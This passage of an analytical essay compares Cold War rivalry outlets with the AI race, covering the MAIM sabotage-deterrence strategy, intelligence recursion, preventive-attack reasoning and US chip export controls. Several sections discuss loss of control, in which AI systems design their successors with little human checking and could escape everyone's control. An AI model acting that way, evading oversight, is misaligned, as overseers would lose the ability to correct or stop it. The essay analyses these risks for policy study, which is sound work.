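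Yet there is little sign that Apollo drew rivalry away from weapons. Between the end of 1960 and the end of 1969, the American intercontinental missile force grew from 12 to 1,054 and the Soviet force from 4 to 1,053. The two countries clearly had enough money and engineers for both missiles and a Moon race, though they might have built even more missiles without the race.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 removed one military danger from the contest. Its parties agreed not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, and to use the Moon only for peaceful purposes. Like the hydrogen bomb pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, it banned something neither side yet had, so neither had to disarm. It was also easier to accept because ground-based missiles could already reach any target that an orbiting bomb could.

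The treaty still allowed ordinary missiles to pass through space and both countries to keep military satellites. The Soviet Union deployed a version of its SS-9 missile that could send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. This came very close to what the treaty prohibited, but the American government did not treat the tests as a violation, since the missiles carried no nuclear warheads.

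Some military uses of space made the rivalry safer. Reconnaissance satellites showed the United States in the early 1960s that the missile gap was imaginary, and later let both sides count each other's silos. They could also help planners choose targets, but they probably calmed more fears than they created.

### Khrushchev's economic challenge

From 1956 Khrushchev argued that war between capitalism and communism was avoidable and that communism would win by producing more. In 1957 he promised that the Soviet Union would soon catch up with the United States in meat, milk and butter per person. In 1959 he argued with Vice-President Nixon about the merits of their countries' household goods at an American exhibition in Moscow. In 1961 his party adopted a programme that promised to overtake American production per person by 1970, which the Soviet economy never came close to doing.

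Economic competition was about as harmless as competition between superpowers can be, since American consumer goods did not threaten Soviet missile bases. It also gave Khrushchev a reason to spend less on the army, and in January 1960 he announced that he would cut it by 1.2 million men. But he justified the cut by pointing to Soviet nuclear missiles, which could deter an attack more cheaply, and he stopped it the following year during the crisis over Berlin. Economic competition had changed the kind of forces he preferred, but it had not made him feel secure enough to do without them.

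Over a longer period, economic and military competition were hard to separate. The electronics and computing industries that made the United States rich also supplied its precision weapons. Soviet economic weakness helped push Gorbachev into accepting unequal terms in the 1980s. By then the Soviet Union was the sort of declining power that Fearon thought might attack before its position worsened. One likely reason it did not is that it still had thousands of nuclear warheads and could expect to deter an invasion however poor it became.

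### What made an outlet safe?

The outlets for the rivalry differed most in what a lead allowed one country to do to the other. Accurate MIRVs threatened the missiles that the other side needed for retaliation, while landing on the Moon or producing more butter did not. A programme's civilian or military label was a less reliable guide to the threat it posed. Sputnik was a scientific satellite, but the rocket that launched it frightened Americans into building missiles. Military spy satellites, on the other hand, were often reassuring.

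How quickly a country could turn its success into a weapon also mattered. A rocket that could launch Sputnik could carry a warhead with fairly few changes. Economic growth took decades to alter the military balance, which gave the other side time to respond. A slow shift can still be dangerous, as Fearon's argument about decline shows, but it rarely forces a government to decide within days.

Secure second-strike forces made defeat in less dangerous contests easier to tolerate. The Soviet Union could give up on the Moon and fall behind in living standards because neither defeat exposed it to attack. A rival's lead in missile accuracy was much more alarming because it threatened second-strike forces.

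Smith's image of channels is helpful for weapons but misleading for rivalry as a whole. When the superpowers capped launchers, they moved money and effort to warheads and guidance because these served the same military purpose. The race to the Moon served a different purpose, so it could continue alongside the arms race without reducing it. Offering rivals a harmless contest is therefore unlikely to be enough. Negotiators also have to look for the closest substitute for whatever they ban. In 1969 that substitute was not hard to find, because the United States had been testing MIRVs for a year.

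## Why would a bid for AI monopoly be dangerous?

If a state seemed close to gaining a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it succeeded. The quickest route to that monopoly might also produce AI systems that nobody controls. How real these dangers are depends on what superintelligence could do, and specialists disagree about whether any AI, however capable, could put one nuclear power at the mercy of another.

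### From a small lead to a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and each generation builds the next. They contrast this with current practice, where AI assists human researchers. With people setting the pace, American and Chinese developers have stayed within months of each other. In a recursion, the leader might speed up so much that no rival could catch up.

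Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its recursion begins, and its research then goes ten times as fast. Over the next six months, it makes 60 months of progress at the old pace while its rival makes 6. The rival may then start its own recursion only six months after the leader did, but the leader's AI is by then five years ahead of anyone else's, measured at the old pace. If the leader's research had only doubled in speed, its lead would have grown to 12 months of progress.

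*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that leading AI companies are planning for something like this. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has talked of doing ten years of research in one year or even a month. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has written that a temporary lead in AI might become durable.

A state with better AI would still have to turn it into power over other states. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would happen through weapons research. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons before its rivals could counter the previous ones, and it might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Leopold Aschenbrenner had described an economic route in June 2024, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*. He thought that once robots had replaced human labour, the leading economy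 might grow by tens of per cent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Rivals could not rely on the leader's promise to use such power peacefully. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because nobody could hold the leader to its promises once it had a strategic monopoly. The leader might also lose control of its AI systems. During a recursion, these systems would have wide freedom to design their successors and people would check little of the work, so even the leader's allies would have reason for alarm.

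Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI monopoly before it succeeded, with methods ranging from covertly interfering with model training to physically damaging data centres. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. They argue that no state will dare to bid for monopoly if every state expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is practical because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, companies with lax security, and fragile chip supply chains.

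MAIM is the deterrence part of a strategy that also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, and the advanced chips behind them, away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which the strategy treats as an interest all states share. Competitiveness means building economic and military strength, for instance by making AI chips and drones at home. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article that sets out the same strategy, calls America's reliance on Taiwan for AI chips a "glaring vulnerability".

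Under the strategy, competition in making chips and drones is safe, but rivals should deter any bid for sole control of superintelligence, above all a recursion. The distinction depends on how a state develops AI, so a state could make such a bid with the same chips it had bought to compete safely.

Some readers, such as Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead take the competitive part to mean making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first. Rivals would find it hard to tell a state with that aim from one trying to get there alone.

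### When a rival would attack

Whether a state should attack a rival's AI project depends on what it would lose by attacking, what it would lose if the rival gained a strategic monopoly, and how likely it thinks that monopoly is. Suppose the state holds 0.5 of everything at stake between the two and would keep only 0.1 under a monopoly. An attack would be sure to stop the project, but the state would lose 0.2 through lost trade and the rival's retaliation, leaving it with 0.3. If it waits, it will have 0.1 if the monopoly arrives and 0.5 if it does not, an average of 0.3 if both outcomes are equally likely. The state should therefore attack if it thinks the monopoly is more than 50 per cent likely.

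Now suppose the rival's success would leave the state with 0.4. Waiting then leaves it with at least 0.4, while attacking still leaves it with 0.3, so it never attacks, even if it is certain the rival will succeed. The answer also depends on the other numbers.

| What the state would keep if the project succeeded | Cost of attacking | Chance that the attack works | The state attacks if it thinks success is more likely than |
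|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% | never attacks |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 60% | 83% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 40% |

The second row explains why an ordinary commercial lead doesn't provoke an attack, and why Hendrycks thinks rivals might tolerate a project that shared its benefits. The third row is more worrying because some ways of attacking AI projects would have very little downside for the attacker, as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state with such an option has little reason to hold back even when its chances of success are poor, and it might act on a suspicion it thought probably wrong. But sabotage has little downside only if the victim fails to trace it or decides not to retaliate, and the attacker can't be sure of either.

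In the fourth row, an unreliable attack makes sense only if the state is nearly sure that the monopoly is coming. If the attack's chance of success were half or less, it would not be justified however much the state feared the monopoly. In the last row, the project escapes everyone's control and leaves the state with nothing. An offer to share the benefits would not help in that case, because there would be none.

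Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so attacking it was much less dangerous than attacking China or the United States would be. The United States also considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, but each time decided that an attack would achieve too little to justify the likely consequences. That history counts against the claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival pulled ahead. However, neither country was about to gain a strategic monopoly, so the two decisions don't show what the United States would have done if one had been.

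### Red lines that nobody can see

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns when a state would carry out its threat. A state that wants to deter another usually sets a *red line* and says it will respond if the other crosses it. Mazarr sees no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

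Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion itself is a usable red line. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation without human help. They add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to act. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect governments to clarify their limits through continuing talks and, if those fail, through early, limited sabotage.

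The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas recursive AI development would happen inside a company, where outsiders might not notice it. There is also no sharp line between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them. If a company kept one manager to approve each new model, the process would not be fully autonomous, but it might be nearly as fast.

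The argument also requires recursion to happen at the right pace. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Oscar Delaney, Peter Wildeford doubted that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Recursion has to be fast enough to carry the leader out of reach, to answer Wildeford, but slow enough for rivals to notice it and intervene, to answer Abecassis. Both conditions hold in the tenfold example above, though the rival has perhaps half a year to detect the recursion, decide what it means and organise an attack that works.

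This is harder because rivals cannot easily observe each other's progress and a sudden advance could surprise them, as Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, pointed out. The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test by detecting its radioactive traces, and even then some senior officials didn't believe, or didn't want to believe, that the American monopoly was ending, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. AI progress leaves no such trace, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficient models shocked many Americans even though DeepSeek was selling a commercial product, not hiding a weapon.

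Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared that two states watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would become nearly paranoid, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency and talks would reduce it. They are right that intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects whatever strategists recommend. But an official policy of sabotage makes each mistake they make more dangerous, because governments are then supposed to act on what their spies report. It also gives governments a reason to hide their projects, because a state that opened its data centres to a rival's inspectors would be showing the rival what to hit.

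### Is this really like nuclear deterrence?

Mutual assured destruction works by punishment, since a nuclear attacker can destroy its enemy's cities and still lose its own. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals are supposed to deny a state its monopoly by sabotaging the attempt. Wildeford and Delaney objected that sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation, and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because rivals sabotage a project over what it threatens to become, not in retaliation for an attack, and a saboteur can stop it without being identified.

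This answers the point about attribution but raises a different problem. Unlike a state that expects punishment, one that expects only failure may think it has nothing to lose by trying. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues argued that giving up a superintelligence project would be about as bad for a state as having a rival wreck it, because it loses the project either way. If it continues, it at least has a chance of succeeding.

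Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some state might race regardless, but say that MAIM would still help. Threats aimed at recursion could steer the state towards less risky methods. Protecting its project would use up money and people it could have spent on research. If it kept hardening its data centres and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would know what it wanted and could consider "sober next steps". Those steps must include war, or the phrase would have no force. MAIM therefore deters a determined state less through the loss of its data centres than through fear of what its rivals would do next, so it depends on the threat of punishment that it was supposed not to need.

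Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. In his view, nuclear peace held because each side knew it could not get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. MAIM also requires AI projects to stay exposed to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Two AI projects that are vulnerable to attack are in some ways like two forces of silo-based missiles, since whichever side disables the other's first keeps its own. But a country would not use its data centres to retaliate. If it lost its leading AI project, it would still have its missiles, submarines and intelligence services, and could sabotage the attacker's project in return. It would therefore have less reason than a Cold War missile commander to use its weapons before it lost them. Sabotage might still start a fight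 that neither side knew how to stop.

Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He thinks that only nuclear weapons could destroy the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland, and that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack. Saboteurs may not need to destroy every site, since delaying the leading project could be enough for a time, but they would have to keep attacking a country that learned from each attempt.

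Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses most of this advice. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would gather as much intelligence on AI as they could and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Above all, they would make their societies and data centres harder to damage by dispersing and protecting them and preparing to keep working through disruption. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

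Hendrycks wants AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr wants them protected. In nuclear strategy, protecting the weapons a state would use to retaliate is stabilising, but protecting its cities so that it can attack safely is not. Whether protecting a data centre is stabilising depends on what its AI could do. If superintelligence could disarm a rival, guarding the project would be like guarding a factory for first-strike weapons. If it couldn't, guarding the data centre would not alarm anyone who understood this, and it would give potential attackers less reason to attack.

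### Whether monopoly is attainable

Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any AI could undo nuclear deterrence. He thinks it would have to enable either a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he considers both very unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. AI might improve the plan, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the plan's chance of success, since there would be no real data to learn from. The defender could also make a strike harder by using decoys, moving its forces at random and cutting its nuclear command systems off from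 outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly concludes that more speculative attacks would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

Fearon thinks missile defence faces even worse physical obstacles. A state worried about a rival's defences could add missiles that change course unpredictably, overwhelm the defences with decoys or deliver its bombs without missiles. Russia has already worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

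If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let a state control its nuclear rivals. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. A conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the prize.

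Fearon makes one large exception, for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and officers. Air-gapped computers would not protect the country's arsenal against that. He considers such powers fanciful and thinks AI propaganda is more likely to spread distrust than obedience. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Fearon's case against easy conquest is persuasive, partly because the defender has many possible responses and needs only one to work. It is less reassuring about the years the defender would need to put those responses in place. Dispersing weapons and rebuilding command systems takes time, and Hendrycks and Khoja mainly fear a state that produces new threats faster than others can respond. Fearon would reply that the leader also has to build factories and train soldiers before an idea becomes a weapon. That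 should slow both sides, though perhaps not equally. He accepts that AI might weaken existing second-strike forces enough to set off a costly and risky arms race, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. A lead well short of a monopoly could therefore still matter in Taiwan, where the United States and China are most likely to fight.

His argument also does not address loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view. The nuclear arsenals that deter governments may not deter an AI system.

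Mazarr questions whether there will be a single moment of victory. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for more intelligence to bring quick results, and new discoveries would still need testing and manufacture. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND described five different AI races between the United States and China in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs. If there are several races, a country can win one and still lose another.

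On this view, talk of a finish line adds to the danger by persuading governments that they must win or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. But states cannot settle the question simply by being cautious, because a government that underestimates what automated research can do may lose its independence, while one that overestimates it may start an unnecessary war with a nuclear power.

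### How close is recursion?

AI already speeds up AI research considerably, though people still take part. The independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It found that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

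On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold, and Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

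A doubling is much smaller than the tenfold jump in the example, and closer to the gradual change Mazarr describes than to a sudden leap. By itself it would not put the United States beyond China's reach, especially since Chinese developers can use AI in their research too. But if AI caused most of the speed-up, as METR thinks likely, a recursion could begin in the same way. METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, and progress may be slower on tasks that are harder to specify, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking.

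AI can now do some research without people. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used conjecture held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem, must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Refuting it was a single well-defined task, while recursive self-improvement would require AI to repeatedly choose the problems, run the experiments and train the next model.

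The METR assessment also shows how little a rival could see. Anthropic let METR study its data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. Beijing would have much less evidence than METR had, unless its espionage was unusually successful.

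### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether it would be better to get through the period before AGI quickly. Kreps fears a long wait more than AGI's arrival. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other. She expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes in such crises. For example, it could model how a rival would interpret a blockade, or show leaders the risks hidden in their own plans.

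Her argument assumes that rivals can see a moderate amount of each other's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and estimates of computing power. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not. Anthropic's redactions are one sign that companies may become more secretive as the information becomes more valuable, so a race could speed up without becoming easier to observe. Governments would then have less time to correct their misunderstandings and no better means of doing so.

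Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too long. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched professional standards on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Brundage's date may still be too early, but agents are improving at a pace much closer to his forecast than to Kreps's.

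Brundage points out that during the Cold War the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways to communicate. In AI, the competitive position can change within weeks or months. A government might therefore believe it had very little time before a rival could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that serious fighting would begin before any leader understood what was happening. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A flash war could happen without any bid for monopoly, but a state that expected a rival to make one would have more reason to put its forces under fast automated control.

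The people building the systems are under the same time pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do so. Brundage reports that outside testers often get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas a couple of years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. A state trying to build superintelligence before its rivals could sabotage the project would be under even more pressure to skip such tests. The threat of sabotage could therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI, although Hendrycks and Khoja intend it to reduce that risk.

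Kreps is right that secrecy is dangerous, but her argument supports making progress more visible rather than faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were already improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks by October 2026. The company kept most of the best evidence for this private.

### Beliefs and reassurance

Leaders would launch a preventive attack only if they believed that a monopoly was possible, that it was coming soon and that an attack would stop it. Mueller therefore thinks that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for war and peace than what governments expect from it.

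So far there is little sign that leaders in Washington or Beijing expect a monopoly soon. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He says most reports on China suggest that its experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. IAPS is only about 70 per cent confident in the first of three premises that the MAIM argument needs to work against China, because the Chinese establishment may continue to find it hard to take talk of decisive strategic advantages seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones, and that planning cyberattacks against a rival's technology is part of any military's ordinary work. This is plausible for espionage and preparation, but ordering an attack would be a much bigger step.

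China might even prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that it could follow closely behind, steal what it could and count on using the technology better. A Chinese attack would then damage the research China hoped to copy. He also warns that a state that had already developed AGI might attack its rivals to keep them from catching up. In both cases, the decision whether to attack would depend on how long the state's leaders expected an advantage to last.

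Attitudes to sabotage could change as well. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of it "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against the real aggression, a bid for total dominance. They expect more people to agree as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In an online discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, one participant from Washington policy circles already thought that calling AI a major security threat and then ruling out military force would be stranger than considering it. Another recalled critics ridiculing people who had raised the possibility. If both governments came to regard sabotage as legitimate, neither would have to overcome the moral objections that helped to restrain Truman and Eisenhower.

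Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into defence, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Defence lowers the chance that an attack works, threats of retaliation increase the harm the attacker expects to suffer, and reassurance raises what the rival expects to keep if it holds back. Defence is expensive and may slow down the AI research it protects, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. It is hard to threaten retaliation convincingly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Both also leave the rival as frightened as before, and a rival that sees the other side fortifying its data centres may think it more likely that a bid for monopoly is under way.

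Reassurance, by contrast, addresses the fear itself. A government could offer rivals a share of the benefits, or agree not to pursue recursive self-improvement if others did the same. Rivals would be more likely to believe a government that acted early, while several countries were still close to the front and none could expect to dictate terms. But a rival that feared loss of control would care more about how the project was run than about its share of the benefits, and it would need access to the project to find out.

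## Is rivalry over chips safer?

Some competition over chips is fairly safe, but none of it is separate from the race for frontier AI. A country can compete by building chip factories at home, selling chips abroad or keeping them from its rival. Building factories is slow and makes a country less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. Selling chips to a rival narrows the gap between the two countries for as long as the sales last. Keeping chips from a rival, which has been American policy towards China since October 2022, is much harder to present as harmless, because it is meant to limit the rival's ability to compete.

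### Why factories look safe

Chip-making is slow and hard to hide. Making advanced chips requires lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The research group Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, presented its plans for the next few generations at a public conference in 2026.

The data centres that hold the chips are also easy to see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to date the opening of each building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, partly from signs that the cooling fans were turning. A rival watching such projects gets months or years of warning, but it might get no warning of an intelligence recursion inside a company.

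*Superintelligence Strategy* adds an argument about Taiwan, which was the only source of high-end AI chips when Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote the paper. They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10 per cent or more. Factories elsewhere would cost more to build and run, but governments could subsidise them as insurance without making China less secure.

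The same strategy predicts that possession of advanced chips "may define a nation's power", because AI agents can do the work of skilled employees and a country can run only as many agents as its chips allow. It recommends building chip factories at home, partly to increase the supply. A factory that only replaces Taiwanese output does not change the balance between rivals, but one that adds to that output gives its owner more compute. Rivals cannot tell the two apart from outside, and Jervis expected even peaceful states to alarm each other under that condition.

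Compute would matter most during a recursion. If two states had equally good models but one had sixteen times as many chips, it could run sixteen times as many automated researchers. That state could gain a growing lead, though it would make less than sixteen times the progress because one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.

The slow pace of building up chips also offers little reassurance once they are in place. A data centre can switch from serving chatbots one week to training a new model the next, which is faster than fitting a warhead to the rocket that launched Sputnik.

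### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said they covered chips "critical for military advantage". The administration added more controls in December 2024.

The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened controls on chips. In July 2025 it lifted a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the earlier limits. The next month it tightened the rules for foreign factories in China. Liu (2025) explains in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* that the Taiwanese company TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had been free to send American equipment to their Chinese plants. From 2026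 they would need licences, which the US government planned to grant for keeping the plants running but not for expanding or upgrading them.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, rated the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), sellers must show that American buyers have enough chips, that the customer has proper security procedures and that a third party has tested the chips in the United States.

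Few H200s seem to have reached China. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. But no H200s had arrived by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), and in July a Commerce official said there had been very few shipments. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s.

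Another way for Chinese companies to get compute was to use chips in other countries. In May 2025 the administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme for licensing chip exports worldwide. This may have let the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence for about a year. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) quotes an industry source who put the number of chips at hundreds of thousands. Chinese companies could also rent computing power from foreign data centres.

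The current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the renting of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold equals only about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

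The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American and pre-approved companies. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves the case-by-case policy on H200s in place.

### How Beijing reads the controls

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to a Chinese state media report, Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry had said much the same about the December 2024 controls, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024). Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar whom Global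 Times interviewed, described American policy as technological containment, driven partly by pressure at home.

China's behaviour suggests that Beijing expects the restrictions to last, and it is better evidence of what the government privately believes than its public complaints are. *AI chip developed by Cambricon*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a systematic campaign to make companies "use domestic", with energy subsidies for data centres that accept less efficient Chinese chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

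China has also used its control over scarce materials. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on rare earth exports, along with port fees for American ships and an antitrust investigation of the American chip company Qualcomm, according to Glavnoe's *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз* (2025). Trump answered with a threat of an extra 100 per cent tariff. Beijing called its measures defensive and said the export controls were not a ban, since it would approve applications that met the rules. Washington describes its own controls in similar terms. The two governments reached a trade truce later in 2025, but China threatened new countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports.

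American policy does little to show Beijing what the chip controls are for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that approving H200 sales just as Congress took more interest in restricting cloud access sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted. The same rules could serve to keep certain chips out of Chinese weapons, which China can tolerate, or to keep the whole country permanently behind in AI, which would be much more threatening.

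### How large is the gap?

China has less than half as much data-centre capacity as the United States, and it is much further behind in AI chips. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) gives power capacities estimated by the research company SemiAnalysis. The other figures in the table measure compute in "H100-equivalents". One unit is the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

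| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of working data centres | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |
| AI compute produced in 2026 | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | just under 4% |
| A leading AI data centre | 81,000 (Horinger) | about 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 7% |
| Compute for training AI | – | about 16 times China's | 6% |

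The comparison of sites comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which summarises a report of 6 November 2026. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX and has more computing capacity than any other AI data centre. It draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while Horinger draws 170. Horinger therefore has 18 per cent of the power but only 7 per cent of the compute, so Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much computing capacity per watt. China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly compensate by building more, but only if it can get enough chips.

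The training figure comes from an Institute for Progress study described in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The study put the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and a million that Chinese users reached through foreign clouds. It projected 8.8 million for 2027, including 2.8 million from foreign clouds. If the November rule worked perfectly, it would remove almost a third of the projected 2027 total. Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

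The United States has a sixteenfold lead in training compute, yet the same study estimates that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes much of China's ability to keep up to *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. This suggests that chips alone may not produce a monopoly. But distillation works only if Chinese developers can query the stronger model. If a company kept its best systems for its own research, Chinese developers could not distil them, just when the company's lead mattered most.

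### Did the controls slow China or help its industry?

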